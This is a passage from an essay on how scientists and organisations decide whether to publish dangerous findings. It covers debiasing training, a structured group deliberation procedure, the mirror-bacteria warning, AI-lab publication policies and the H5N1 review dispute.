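That is a reduction of 19 per cent, as the published abstract of *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* reports. The accepted manuscript's abstract gave 29 per cent, which doesn't fit the shares. The students had picked their own training dates, so better decision-makers may have signed up earlier. Sellier and colleagues adjusted for grades and reasoning scores and still found an effect. They also compared students who trained within a day before the class with those who trained within a day after it, and found a larger gap, though among only 50 people. Students who had trained six or seven weeks before the class did about as well as those who had trained recently. But most trained students still made the wrong choice. PsyPost's *Rewiring decision making* also cautions that this was a single field experiment that others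 need to repeat.

Professionals may benefit too. In *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025) gave about 40 minutes of training to analysts who assess threats such as floods and terrorism for a European government. The 56 analysts who completed both tests showed less confirmation bias afterwards, as did a comparison group of students who were also trained. But the second test came straight after the training, and again there was no untrained group.

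Their study also measured something close to intellectual humility. Both analysts and students thought they were less biased than the average person, and training reduced this belief only a little. The belief had no detectable relation to how biased they were. So if one of the five says she is probably the most or least objective person in the room, the others learn nothing about her judgement.

Some evidence suggests that humility improves with practice. In experiments by the psychologist Igor Grossmann and colleagues, people kept a diary of each day's most significant events for a month. Afterward, those who had written about themselves in the third person more readily admitted the limits of their knowledge and considered other people's views when reasoning about their personal conflicts. Such conflicts are very different from decisions about a dangerous result, but the exercise might help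 a holder who feels attacked by a colleague's objection.

The wider evidence is less encouraging than the game studies. Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases*, found 54 randomised trials with 10,941 participants. The average effect was 0.26 standard deviations, which would put a typical trained student ahead of about 60 per cent of untrained ones. Every trial had an unclear or high risk of flaws that could distort its result, and Swaryandini and colleagues say it is still an open question whether the benefits carry over to real decisions.

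Longer courses may help more. *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases* (Bishop et al., 2026) tested a one-semester university class on five rules of reasoning. The effects on four of them exceeded 0.8 standard deviations and lasted at least 16 months after the class ended.

### What ethics and dual-use teaching can do

A scientist can reason well and still put her career first, so training in judgement is only part of what is needed. Research-ethics courses aim to improve motives as well. Antes, Murphy and colleagues (2009), in *A Meta-Analysis of Ethics Instruction Effectiveness in the Sciences*, combined 26 evaluations and called the overall benefit modest. A later meta-analysis, which pooled older and newer studies of 106 courses and about 10,000 people, found sizeable benefits and concluded that the teaching had improved considerably over the preceding decade. Steele, Mulhearn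 and colleagues, in *How Do We Know What Works?*, stress that results vary considerably between programmes.

The results of ethics training also vary with what evaluators measure. *Effective strategies for research integrity training* analysed 30 studies and concluded that evaluators should judge each kind of learning separately. Students gained more knowledge when they discussed ethical standards and applied them to practical problems, but someone who knows a standard may not follow it when a rival is about to publish. In business, where the temptations are at least comparable, *A meta-analytic investigation of business ethics instruction* found that 25 programmes had a minimal effect on ethical awareness, perceptions and behaviour.

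Few life scientists have been taught about misuse. In the survey by Greene and colleagues, 70 per cent had attended training on laboratory accidents but only 13 per cent on deliberate misuse. Swiss graduate students interviewed for *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* said their courses left out misuse even when they covered biosafety and scientific integrity. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* describes similar ignorance in countries from Argentina to Ukraine, and the calls for university courses that followed.

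These surveys are good evidence that scientists need the information. They don't show that receiving it improves scientists' decisions, because none of them tracked what trained scientists later published or withheld. The training studies discussed here measured forecasts of world events, answers to test questions, a choice in a fictional motor race, accounts of personal conflicts, and what students had learned from ethics courses, but none measured a real decision about whether to publish a dangerous result.

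### A programme for a laboratory

A laboratory can still build something sensible from this if it knows which parts are guesses. Two existing projects offer models. *Dual-Use Quickscan* presents a web tool that life scientists can use to check whether their research might be open to misuse. *Human judgement forecasting tournaments* describes two small contests for trainee public-health specialists in England, one with nine questions and the other with eight, about events up to three months ahead. The organisers emailed only 17 people, so a contest on this scale would suit an ordinary department.

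| What the laboratory does | Time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Trains everyone in probability, starting with how often similar events have happened | One hour a year | Supported by random assignment in four tournaments, on political and economic questions |
| Uses a debiasing exercise with practice and personal feedback | One to two hours a year | Partly supported: test results lasted two to three months, and one field study found a benefit |
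| Runs a scored forecasting contest on its own field, for instance on when a software maker will release a fix | Ten questions a quarter | Practice helped in the tournaments; its value for publication decisions is a guess |
| Discusses past dual-use cases and checks each new project for misuse | Half a day, then an hour per project | Supported for knowledge; a guess for behaviour |
| Rehearses a decision about an invented result, with a junior member arguing against the senior one | Half a day a year | A guess, aimed at courage |
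| Chooses deciders by reasoning ability and forecasting record, and ignores how they rate themselves | Ongoing | Partly supported, for forecasting only |
| Asks former collaborators how a person handled credit and confidences | Before appointment | A guess |

The forecasting contest will be more useful for teaching people than for assessing them. Suppose a member often gives a 10 per cent chance to events that happen 17 per cent of the time. The laboratory would need about 130 of her 10 per cent forecasts, on unrelated events, to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the error while accepting a one-in-twenty chance of wrongly flagging a well-calibrated colleague. At ten questions a quarter, that would take more than three years, even if she said 10 per cent every time. Gross overconfidence shows up much sooner, so the contest can rule out a bad decider more easily than it can identify the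 best one.

The yearly intervals in the table are guesses too. The game's effect had faded somewhat after two or three months, so a laboratory that expects a decision soon should probably repeat the exercise just before it.

The five already have their result and can't spend a semester on critical thinking, but they can take the hour of probability training this week and check their estimate again against past cases. None of them is likely to have all seven qualities, but they can name who has each one. If none of them knows how software makers handle a report, or none has ever openly disagreed with the most senior member, they can look for that quality in the next person they tell.

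## Running the deliberation and keeping to its result

The five researchers have rough estimates and know which of them is good at what, but they still have to turn five opinions into one decision. If they just sit down and talk, the outcome may depend on who speaks first, or on the facts that everybody already knew. A fixed order of work guards against both:

1. Restrict access to the result and list everyone who knows it.
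2. Write down the question and the options.
3. Have each person make a written estimate before any discussion.
4. Share the facts and reasons behind the estimates.
5. Have someone argue against the favoured option.
6. Imagine that the decision has failed, and explain why.
7. Estimate again, privately.
8. Decide by a rule that the group chose at the start.
9. Record any dissent.
10. Set a date to review the decision.

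Researchers have tested several of these steps on other kinds of decision, but the full sequence is a reasonable guess at what would work for a dangerous result. If an attack is already under way and the five have only an hour, they should probably keep the written estimates, the sharing of facts and the fixed rule.

### Before anyone argues

Restricting access guards against leaks, which become more likely with each person who knows. Conjecture, an AI company, calculates in its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) that if each of 30 people has a 95 per cent chance of keeping the company's secrets, the chance that all of them do is 0.95^30, or 21 per cent. For five people it is 77 per cent. *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, does a similar calculation for 100 people who are each 99.5 per cent reliable, and puts the chance of a leak at 60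 per cent. That is roughly the chance that nobody leaks, and the chance of a leak is 39 per cent. A second person can easily catch an error like this, so the five should check one another's calculations.

Written records can leak too. Conjecture tells its staff to share secret information by word of mouth where possible. But a group that writes nothing down can't check later what it thought. The five can keep one record, on paper or on a computer that never goes online, that calls the finding only "the result" and leaves out the product's name and all technical detail.

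Next they write down the question, because "Should we publish?" can mean several things. One member may be picturing the full method posted online next week and another a private warning to the software's maker, so their estimates would differ even if they agreed on every fact. A better question names the option, the harm and the period: "If we publish the full method next month, how likely is it that someone uses it to disrupt a hospital within two years?" The options should include waiting three months, warning one defender and announcing only that a problem exists. *I've Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021) reviews experiments on group decisions and reports that groups shared information better and made better decisions when they had to rank all the options.

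Then each person writes an estimate alone, before hearing anyone else's. In their 2021 book *Noise*, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe an insurance company whose executives expected two of their underwriters to differ by about 10 per cent when pricing the same risk. The typical difference was 55 per cent. Averaging reduces this unwanted variation, which they call noise. The average of five judgements has less than half the noise of one, provided the judgements are independent.

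### Five estimates and four answers

Publishing still gains 20 if it causes no harm and loses 100 if it does, so its expected value is 20 − 120*p*, where *p* is the chance of harm. It breaks even when *p* is about 16.7 per cent. For the chance of harm, the professor writes down 30 per cent, the student 4, the programmer 10, the mathematician 12, and the fifth member, a former hospital technician, 40.

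| Whose estimate, or which average, the group uses | Chance of harm | Value of publishing | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First speaker (the professor) | 30% | −16 | Wait |
| Mean | 19.2% | −3 | Wait |
| Median | 12% | +5.6 | Publish |
| Most optimistic member (the student) | 4% | +15.2 | Publish |

A majority vote gives the same answer as the median, because three of the five estimates are below the break-even point. The mean fits these stakes better, since the value of publishing falls steadily as the chance of harm rises, and the mean takes account of how high the technician's estimate is. But it depends heavily on that one estimate. If she had written 25 instead of 40, the mean would have been 16.2 per cent and the group would have published. Some forecasters would instead take the geometric mean of the odds (the fifth root of the product of the five odds), which gives a probability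 of about 15 per cent and also favours publishing.

Now suppose that nobody writes anything down and the professor speaks first. Each of the others moves halfway from their own view towards the professor's 30 per cent. They say 17, 20, 21 and 35, all above the break-even point, so the group is unanimous for waiting, although three members privately favoured publishing. If the same five people, with the same evidence, hear from the student first and the others move halfway towards the student's 4 per cent, the mean is 11.6 and they publish.

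The estimates differ by a factor of ten, which suggests that the members know different things. They should find out what those things are before choosing between the mean and the median.

### Sharing what each person knows

Psychologists study this problem with *hidden profiles*, tasks in which the best option becomes clear only when people combine what each of them knows. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* gives an example with three judges and two job candidates. Candidate A has six strengths and three weaknesses, and candidate B has three strengths and six weaknesses. All three judges know A's weaknesses and B's strengths, but each knows only two of A's strengths and two of B's weaknesses. Each judge therefore prefers B, the worse candidate.

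Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 such studies in a 2012 meta-analysis. Groups were eight times less likely to find the best option when the information was split up than when every member had all of it, according to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*. Nicholson and colleagues report that, in the same meta-analysis, the quality of a group's decision correlated at 0.56 with the share of members' separate information that the group managed to pool, but at only 0.25 with the share of the discussion spent on such information. So getting every fact out seems to matter more than discussing each one at length.

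Neither voting nor averaging can combine evidence that different members of a group hold separately. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives the example of three people judging a suspect. All of them know the same two pieces of incriminating evidence, and each also knows a different piece of exonerating evidence. Each would say "guilty", so the vote would be unanimous, even though the group as a whole has more evidence for acquitting the suspect than for convicting.

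People also share information better when they don't yet know what the others want. In one experiment that Nicholson and colleagues describe, 40 per cent of groups solved a hidden profile when they exchanged facts before preferences, compared with 7 per cent when they started with preferences. The five should therefore keep their estimates in sealed envelopes while they go round the table. Each person shares the relevant facts they know, without giving a number, and somebody lists the facts and who supplied them. In another experiment, groups pooled more information and made better decisions when it was clear who knew what.

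By one calculation, almost half of all groups would still miss the best option after sharing everything they know, because people give more weight to facts that fit the view they started with. Writing down an estimate, as in the third step, could make this worse by committing people to it. The five can reduce this risk by agreeing that nobody has to defend a first estimate.

A facilitator can also help. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) gave 138 groups of three strangers a hidden-profile hiring task in an online chat. In some groups, an AI model that hadn't been told which candidate was best summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and raised objections when agreement came too quickly. All three members chose the right candidate in 32.6 per cent of groups without the model. With it, the rate was 56.5 per cent, both when the model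 wrote to the whole group and when it wrote to each member privately. When it wrote to the whole group, members revealed an average of 2.3 privately held facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 in groups without it.

Some of that gain may have come from agreement alone. A group counted as correct only if all three members chose the right candidate, and groups with a facilitator were much more likely to be unanimous, whether their choice was right or wrong. The study also can't show which of the three kinds of help mattered. The five shouldn't type their secret into a commercial AI service, but one of them can act as facilitator by summarising, asking the quietest member to speak and staying out of the argument.

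All these experiments used problems with a known right answer, usually with volunteers who had no career at stake. The five have no answer to check against, and one of them is a student who may not want to contradict her professor. They probably need the structure more than the volunteers did, but nobody has measured how much it would help them.

### Arguing the opposite case and imagining failure

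By now the group will usually lean one way, and its members will have started looking for support for that side. The traditional remedy is to ask one of them to argue for the other side, but the evidence for it is mixed. Nicholson and colleagues cite a study in which groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that talked freely, but reported more personal friction. In another study, where each member had to argue for one of the candidates, more of the unshared information came out, but the decisions were no better.

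Real disagreement improved both the discussion and the decision. If one of the five sincerely prefers the other option, that person should argue for it. The group should assign someone to do so only if nobody does. The group also needs to make sure the argument happens. In another experiment, groups that made a specific "if-then" plan to review the advantages of the options they liked less did better than groups that only promised to. The five could write, "If we are about to vote, we will first read out the advantages of every option we are rejecting."

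The next step is a *premortem*, an exercise devised by Gary Klein in which a group imagines that its plan has already failed and lists the reasons. It is meant to counter overconfidence. People seem to work harder at explaining an event when they treat it as certain. Nicholson and colleagues knew of no earlier experimental test of the premortem, so they tried a similar exercise in two studies with a hidden-profile hiring task. The exercise improved both information exchange and decision quality.

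The five need to imagine two failures. In one, they published and an attacker used their method against a hospital. In the other, they kept quiet, an attacker found the flaw independently, and the hospital had no warning. If they imagined only the first, the exercise would bias them toward silence. Each person should write for ten minutes before anyone reads aloud, for the same reason they wrote their first estimates alone.

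### Estimating again and deciding

The members then open the envelopes and make new estimates, again in private. The technician has explained that her old hospital took more than a year to install urgent updates. The student wrote 4 per cent because she thought the maker could switch off the vulnerable feature remotely, but the programmer has told her that this works only on newer models. The new estimates are 25 per cent from the professor, 12 from the student, 18 from the programmer, 20 from the mathematician and 35 from the technician. The mean is 22 and the median 20, so publishing the full method now looks like a mistake on either measure. They can do the same calculation for a private warning to the maker.

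Members' estimates may move closer together because of new facts or social pressure. Each member who changes an estimate should therefore write down which fact changed it. If a member can write only "the professor seemed very sure", the group should return to that member's first estimate.

Estimating, discussing and estimating again is standard in *structured expert elicitation*, a family of methods for getting usable probabilities from specialists when data are scarce. In one such method, the IDEA protocol, specialists investigate a question, estimate privately, discuss their differences and estimate privately again, and somebody then combines the results. In trials, the second estimates were generally more accurate. The mathematician Roger Cooke weighted experts by how well they answered test questions in their field whose answers the organiser already knew. On held-back questions, his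 weights have generally done better than equal ones. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) recommends structured elicitation for AI safety, where evidence is also sparse. To use Cooke's weights, the five would need good test questions about attackers and hospitals. Without such questions, they should weight everyone equally.

The members must choose the rule for combining their estimates before anyone opens an envelope. In the first round, the mean was above the break-even point, which favored waiting, and the median was below it, which favored publishing. A member who wanted either result could have found a respectable reason to use the average that gave it. A sensible rule for a full release is to go ahead only if both the mean and the median are below the break-even point, and otherwise to wait until the review date. This rule holds back some good publications,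 but fewer than letting any one member block release.

A member who still disagrees should write down why. The note gives the next reviewer the best available argument against the decision, and it stops members from falsely remembering later that they had doubts all along. The evidence for this step is weaker than for the earlier ones, because the experiments on dissent measured its effect on discussion, not the later effect of a written record. Dissenters also need an alternative to leaking, so the group might let any member who brings new evidence call an early review.

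The review date keeps a temporary silence from becoming permanent through neglect. The group should set it for when they expect to know something new, such as whether the maker has released a fix. The five can also list events that would prompt an earlier review, such as an attack or another group's paper on the same subject. At the review, someone who argued against the original decision should open the discussion.

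### How biologists decided to warn about mirror life

Living things build their proteins from left-handed molecules and their DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror organism would reverse both. Nobody has made one, but some synthetic biologists, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell. They had good reason to, since mirror-image molecules break down slowly in the body and might make long-lasting medicines.

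A small group of biologists came to suspect that mirror bacteria could be extremely dangerous, and discussed it privately before telling the public. Immune systems recognise many microbes by the shape of their molecules, and might largely miss a mirror-image microbe. The people who could build a mirror cell didn't know enough about immunology, ecology and plant disease to judge what it would do outside the laboratory. They therefore brought in specialists from those fields, much as a group with a hidden profile has to pool what its members separately know.

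In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in *Science*, along with a technical report of about 300 pages. Adamala and other former supporters of the research signed it, as did Esvelt, who had argued for reviewing risky work before it starts. They recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria unless new evidence showed them to be safe, and that funders refuse to pay for work with that aim. They did not want to stop research on mirror-image molecules in general.

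They left out a working method because nobody had one. They disclosed the danger and a general account of how someone might eventually make mirror bacteria. This was an attention hazard, and they couldn't take it back. But they thought mirror bacteria were probably at least a decade away, so governments and funders had time to act before the knowledge was of much use to an attacker. Few laboratories could have made progress in secret, and many might have continued openly without realising the risk. The case for a public warning was therefore much stronger than it would be for a software flaw that a criminal could exploit next week.

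Critics thought the danger too speculative and distant to justify restrictions, and some chemists feared that restrictions would hinder useful work on mirror-image molecules. Scientists met in Paris in June 2025 and in Manchester that September to discuss the issue. Participants broadly agreed that nobody should make a mirror cell, but not about where restrictions should begin on the long path from single molecules to a living organism. By publishing, the group had shifted the debate from whether there was a danger to which work to restrict, a question it could hardly have settled in private.

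As a deliberation, the warning had two weaknesses that the five could avoid. It did not include the signers' separate estimates of the risk, so readers can't tell whether all 38 were equally worried or a few had persuaded the rest. And people who disagreed had little reason to sign. The 38 signatures are therefore weaker evidence than 38 independent judgements would be, although several signers were arguing against their own research.

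### Rules that organisations have written down

The five are improvising their procedure. An organisation that expects to face such decisions can agree on one before anybody has a result to defend. Four sets of rules from AI research differ mainly in who decides and in what happens if nobody acts.

| Rules | Who decides | If nobody acts | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjecture | Project members and a coordinator, with outside advisers before publication | A secret stays secret | Adopted in 2022 |
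| Partnership on AI | Research leaders, after earlier discussion of consequences | Publication goes ahead as usual | Recommended in 2021 |
| Wasil and colleagues | Company leaders, advised by a review board | The paper stays in a private store | Proposed |
| Navaie | A committee of at least three, including outsiders | Publication, because withholding needs signed approval | Proposed in 2026 |

Conjecture wanted to prevent the spread of ideas that might speed up the development of very capable AI. It sorted projects into three levels: secret, for named individuals; private, for named groups; and public. Anyone could ask to start a project as secret, and the coordinator had to justify refusing. To move a project from secret to private, every member and the coordinator had to agree. To make a project public, every member had to agree, and a strong majority of trusted outsiders had to approve.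 The coordinator could veto the members' decision to let somebody new into a secret.

This makes secrecy easy to start and hard to end, because every member has a veto. That may suit a company that thinks leaks could be catastrophic, but a group whose result could help defenders should be more reluctant to copy it. The penalties are more widely useful. The company said it would dismiss anyone who leaked deliberately, including senior leaders, but it asked staff to report accidental leaks quickly and promised particular leniency in the first months. People who expect punishment for a slip are likely to hide it when the group most needs to know. Conjecture also planned to review the policy every quarter, but it published the rules while still trying them out, so it reported no results.

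Partnership on AI, a group of companies, universities and other organisations, takes a gentler approach in *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021). The paper makes six recommendations to researchers, their leaders, and conferences and journals. It asks leaders to discuss possible harms when researchers are first choosing a project, because they can still change the plan easily. It also asks leaders to commend people who point out harms, since a researcher who does so may fear losing funding or having a paper rejected. This addresses the career pressures that make holders favour publication. But the paper gives no rule for what to do when people still disagree after discussing a risk.

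Wasil and colleagues propose such a rule for companies developing advanced AI. A review board with at least one member each from the technical safety, governance and security teams would read risky papers and advise the company's leaders. Researchers would first fill in a questionnaire on possible misuse, the effect on competition between companies, and alternatives to full disclosure. Wasil and colleagues admit that people may treat the questionnaire as a formality, and that board members may fear retaliation if they oppose a paper their bosses like. Parts of the proposal had already been tried. The AI company DeepMind had a committee that met every two weeks to discuss projects and papers, and in 2019 Partnership on AI had AI researchers act as a review panel deciding on an imaginary paper. But companies seldom publish the details of their reviews, so outsiders can't tell how well the reviews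 work.

Navaie's proposal puts the burden on those who want secrecy. The committee includes the lead researcher, an independent safety reviewer and an outside expert in the field. (A company's own safety team can replace the outside expert if the knowledge is proprietary, though important safety claims still need a named external reviewer.) The members complete and sign a five-part form:

- who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale;
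- how plausible the harm is and how large it could be;
- whether removing details or limiting access would reduce it;
- how much to release;
- when, or under what condition, to consider releasing more.

Any missing part is a reason not to approve the restriction. A public log lists the members' names, the kinds of material withheld and the review date. Anyone can challenge the restriction, and a second committee, with at least half its members new to the case, then reviews it. Navaie hopes that people who sign their names will reason more carefully.

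The form would have helped in several cases from earlier sections, but it has no question about what defenders lose while the material is secret. The five should add one, or they may write a thorough account of only one side. The public log is also risky, because an attacker could learn from it that a secret exists, roughly what it concerns and whose computers to break into. An appeal raises the risk of a leak. A second committee of three needs at least two new members, and if each is 95 per cent reliable, they add about a 10 per cent chance of a leak. That may be acceptable if the first committee had a stake in the answer. Navaie used eight papers to test a way of scoring papers against the wider code, but hasn't tested the committee procedure.

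### Sealed predictions and later audits

Holders can get some of the feedback they usually lack by writing down predictions that somebody can check later and storing them so that nobody can quietly change them.

Scientists have long used sealed claims to prove who made a discovery first. In the seventeenth century, Robert Hooke published his law of springs as an anagram and revealed the solution later. Wasil and colleagues propose a modern version, in which researchers put a risky paper in an encrypted private store with a time stamp and a statement of why they held it back. They publish both if another team publishes a similar finding, and may publish them after a set time if no one does. The researchers keep some of the credit, so waiting is less painful. Their statement would also record what they believed before they knew the outcome.

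The five can do this with a *cryptographic hash*, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing one character of the file changes the code, and nobody can practically recover the text from the code. Before calculating the code, they add a long string of random characters to their record so that an outsider can't find the contents by testing likely guesses. They then give the code to a lawyer or post it publicly. When the danger has passed, they release the record, and anyone can check that it matches the code. A committee that wanted a public log could post the code instead of a description and name its members later.

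Disasters are rare, so the record should also include forecasts of events that will be settled within a year or so, such as whether the maker releases a fix by March, another group publishes the same result, or half the hospitals install the update within six months. Some forecasts depend on what the group decides, so the members should make one set for publishing and another for waiting, then score the set that applies. If the student gave another group a 10 per cent chance of publishing first, the technician gave it 40, and another group does publish first, their squared errors are 0.81 and 0.36. One such event is weak evidence about either forecaster, but 20 laboratories that each checked ten forecasts would have 200, enough to show whether people in this position tend to be too hopeful about fixes.

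An auditor can also judge the reasoning, and should read the record before learning what happened, because people who know the outcome tend to think it was obvious. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein also suggest a noise audit, in which people in the same organisation judge the same case separately. A laboratory could give an old, harmless case to three of its teams. If one team would publish at once, another would warn the maker and the third would tell nobody, the laboratory's decisions depend largely on who makes them.

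Audits can't show what would have happened if the group had chosen differently. They will also miss the secrets that are still too dangerous to open, so the cases auditors see will look safer than the rest. A laboratory can partly correct for this by counting its sealed records each year, including those it can't yet open. It can also ask whoever last voted to keep each one closed what would change their mind.

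## Bringing in outsiders: review boards, journals and governments

A group can follow every step of that procedure and still be wrong about something none of its members knows. The five researchers understand one weakness very well, but they know little about criminals or spies, and each stands to gain or lose from the paper. Outsiders could help with both problems, but consulting them lets more people learn the secret, and some of those people will have interests of their own.

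### Whose job it is to judge misuse

People disagree about whether scientists should judge the risk of misuse at all. *Addressing the risks of dual use research* (Lev and Keren, 2025) considers the view that scientists carry the whole responsibility because they are well placed to see how others might misuse their studies. It also considers the opposing view, that knowledge is so valuable that scientists should spend all their time producing it.

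Lev and Keren think scientists can't ignore misuse, because the benefits of knowledge don't always outweigh the harm. But they doubt that scientists can assess the risk of misuse alone. The precautionary principle, roughly the rule that people should hold back when serious harm is possible, gives a scientist little guidance. Weighing risks against benefits is more helpful, but she will make mistakes because of her biases and the gaps in her knowledge. Lev and Keren would therefore divide the work between scientists and others who can make a fuller and less biased analysis.

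Douglas sees some practical advantages in dividing the work this way. Scientists and regulators would not both assess the same experiment, people with security expertise would do the part they are best at, and one agency could assess whole kinds of research at once. He imagines an agency whose only job is to advise scientists, editors and officials on how people are likely to use particular knowledge. But scientists can leave the work to others only if others are doing it, and they seldom were when Douglas wrote in 2014. Committees that review research on human subjects looked at how scientists did the research, and were generally not instructed to consider what others might do with the results.

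### What each side lacks

*Reconciling Regulation with Scientific Autonomy in Dual-use Research* (Evans, Selgelid and Simpson, 2022) gives two reasons not to leave the decision to scientists and publishers. The risks often concern national security, which few scientists know much about, and a proper assessment may need classified information they cannot see. Both groups also gain from publishing, since scientists need publications for their careers and publishers make money from them.

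Outside advice may have little influence on a journal's decision to publish. In an early case, in 2005, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a new panel that advised the US government, considered a paper that *Science* had already accepted on reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus. The board voted unanimously for publication, but the journal's editor, Donald Kennedy, said he would have published the paper even if the board had voted against it.

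Outsiders also lack some of the knowledge they need. A security official may know which groups want a weapon but not whether they could make a published method work. To find out, the official has to ask scientists, who may be the people hoping to publish. Evans and colleagues add that regulators fear blame for an attack, as holders do, and seldom get credit for a cure, so they will tend to underrate benefits and overrate harms.

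The example with a gain of 20 and a loss of 100 shows how much this matters. The shares of credit and blame below are invented.

| Who decides | Gain they count | Harm they count | They publish if the chance of harm is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who counts everything | 20 | 100 | 17% |
| An author who gets all the credit and a fifth of the blame | 20 | 20 | 50% |
| An official who gets a quarter of the credit and all the blame | 5 | 100 | 5% |

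The official blocks a paper that ought to come out when the risk is 10 per cent, and the author publishes one that ought to wait when the risk is 22 per cent, the average the five reached in their second round. The two would disagree even if they had the same evidence and made the same forecast. So when the five consult outsiders, they should ask for estimates before they ask for a verdict. A police specialist's opinion on whether to publish may reflect the specialist's job, but an estimate of how often gangs copy published methods is harder to distort, and somebody can check it later.

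### The bird flu papers and the first vote

The H5N1 dispute of 2011–12 is still the fullest test of outside review. H5N1 influenza was devastating birds and had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin each made a version that passed through the air between ferrets, which scientists use to study how influenza spreads in people. The results suggested that the natural virus might one day cause a pandemic, but they might also help somebody start one.

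Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*. The White House's national security staff saw the manuscripts and took their worries to the health department, which asked the NSABB for advice. *H5N1* (Ehrlich, 2014), a retired judge's critique of the review, reports that the board and its working group spent hundreds of hours on the papers in closed meetings. In December 2011 the board advised the journals to publish the general conclusions but leave out the details needed to repeat the work. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the vote was unanimous, mainly because members thought the expected benefits did not justify the security risk. The board had no legal power to stop the papers or change them, as *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) points out.

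In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced that they would pause this kind of experiment for 60 days. The pause lasted a year, though it did nothing about the results that already existed. Any of them could have broken the pause, so Douglas takes it as some evidence that individual scientists can slow dangerous research, even if they can't stop it.

The board wanted vetted scientists and health officials to receive the missing details, but the plan failed because nobody took on the job of deciding who qualified, sending the details and answering for any leak. *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity* explains that no authority was both able and willing to do it, because one laboratory was in the Netherlands and one of the journals was international. Ken Berns, a member of the board, said in *One Study, Two Paths* that "no agency was willing to take it on".

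A World Health Organization (WHO) meeting in Geneva that February ended with a letter from 22 scientists and health officials in 11 countries who wanted both papers published in full. Fouchier and Kawaoka presented unpublished data there and clarified some points about their results. They revised their papers afterwards.

### The second vote

The US government reconvened the board on 29 and 30 March 2012. Members read the revised papers, questioned the researchers, and heard from influenza experts, editors and security officials, some of them in a classified briefing. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the board voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions once he had made some scientific clarifications. The board also said he should not add information that would let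 somebody make a highly dangerous virus that could spread through the air between mammals.

The majority and the minority disagreed about a factual question, whether Fouchier's revised paper would enable anyone to cause harm in the near term. The 12 thought it would not, and the six thought it would, "immediately and directly". The majority also expected the findings to help health officials recognise dangerous strains in birds and other animals. The minority replied that wild viruses might evolve differently from laboratory ones, that looking for the laboratory changes could distract people from more important ones, and that existing surveillance was too slow to catch a fast-spreading virus anyway.

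The board gave no probabilities, so nobody can tell how far apart the two sides were. The six may have put the chance of misuse at 20 per cent or at 80 per cent, and the 12 may have put it at 15 per cent or close to zero.

The vote is also hard to interpret because the choices had changed. According to Scientific American's *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications*, officials had in effect ruled out partial publication before the meeting, leaving members to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing. A member who still preferred the December plan had to vote for one of these extremes, so the 12 votes don't show that 12 people thought full publication was best. *One Study, Two Paths* reports that the board had come to see the research as less dangerous than it first seemed, but Berns said that members had also found no way to make redaction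 work, a reason that would have applied however dangerous the papers were.

Michael Osterholm, an influenza expert who had voted for Kawaoka's paper and against Fouchier's, complained in a six-page letter to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had funded both studies and also ran the board. He objected to the NIH's choice of agenda and speakers. The news service of CIDRAP, the research centre that Osterholm directs, describes the letter in *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision*. CTV News gives an example from the letter, that members heard how the findings could help surveillance but had no briefing on how well surveillance worked. Osterholm also predicted that Fouchier's next paper would raise the same problem.

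In CIDRAP's *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012), an NIH official answers that Osterholm had misunderstood some points and had not commented on the draft agenda when he had the chance. The minority's published reasons included the weakness of surveillance, so some members knew about it. A briefing might still have changed a few votes. An agency that wasn't funding the research would have been a better choice to draw up the agenda.

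In April the head of the NIH accepted the advice for himself and the health secretary (Collins 2012, *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review*). Kawaoka's paper came out in May, but Fouchier still had to deal with his own government.

### The Dutch export licence

The American dispute took the Dutch government by surprise. According to UNODA (2021), the United Nations' disarmament office, Dutch officials thought an export licence was the only instrument they had. They reasoned that sending the paper to a journal abroad meant exporting sensitive technology, and that the legal exemption for basic research did not cover it. Fouchier refused. "We simply will never apply for an export permit on a scientific manuscript," he says in CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*.

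He then applied under protest. Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) reports that he could otherwise have faced up to six years in prison. The government granted the licence in April 2012, and *Science* published the paper in June.

Erasmus challenged the licence requirement in court as a matter of principle. A district court agreed with the government in September 2013, but an appeal court in Amsterdam annulled that ruling in the summer of 2015. (UNODA dates the decision to 22 June and Arms Control Law to 15 July.) The appeal judges held that Erasmus had no case because it had received the licence. They did not find that the government had been wrong, so after three years of litigation it was still unclear whether a Dutch scientist needs permission to publish.

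### What the review improved and what it left unsettled

Outside review improved the decision in some ways. It made the researchers explain their results more carefully, and it led the board to judge the two papers separately, which mattered a great deal. The board also published the minority's reasons, so later readers can see what was argued. No known attack has drawn on either paper, but that is weak evidence that publishing them was right, since the six dissenters never claimed that an attack was certain.

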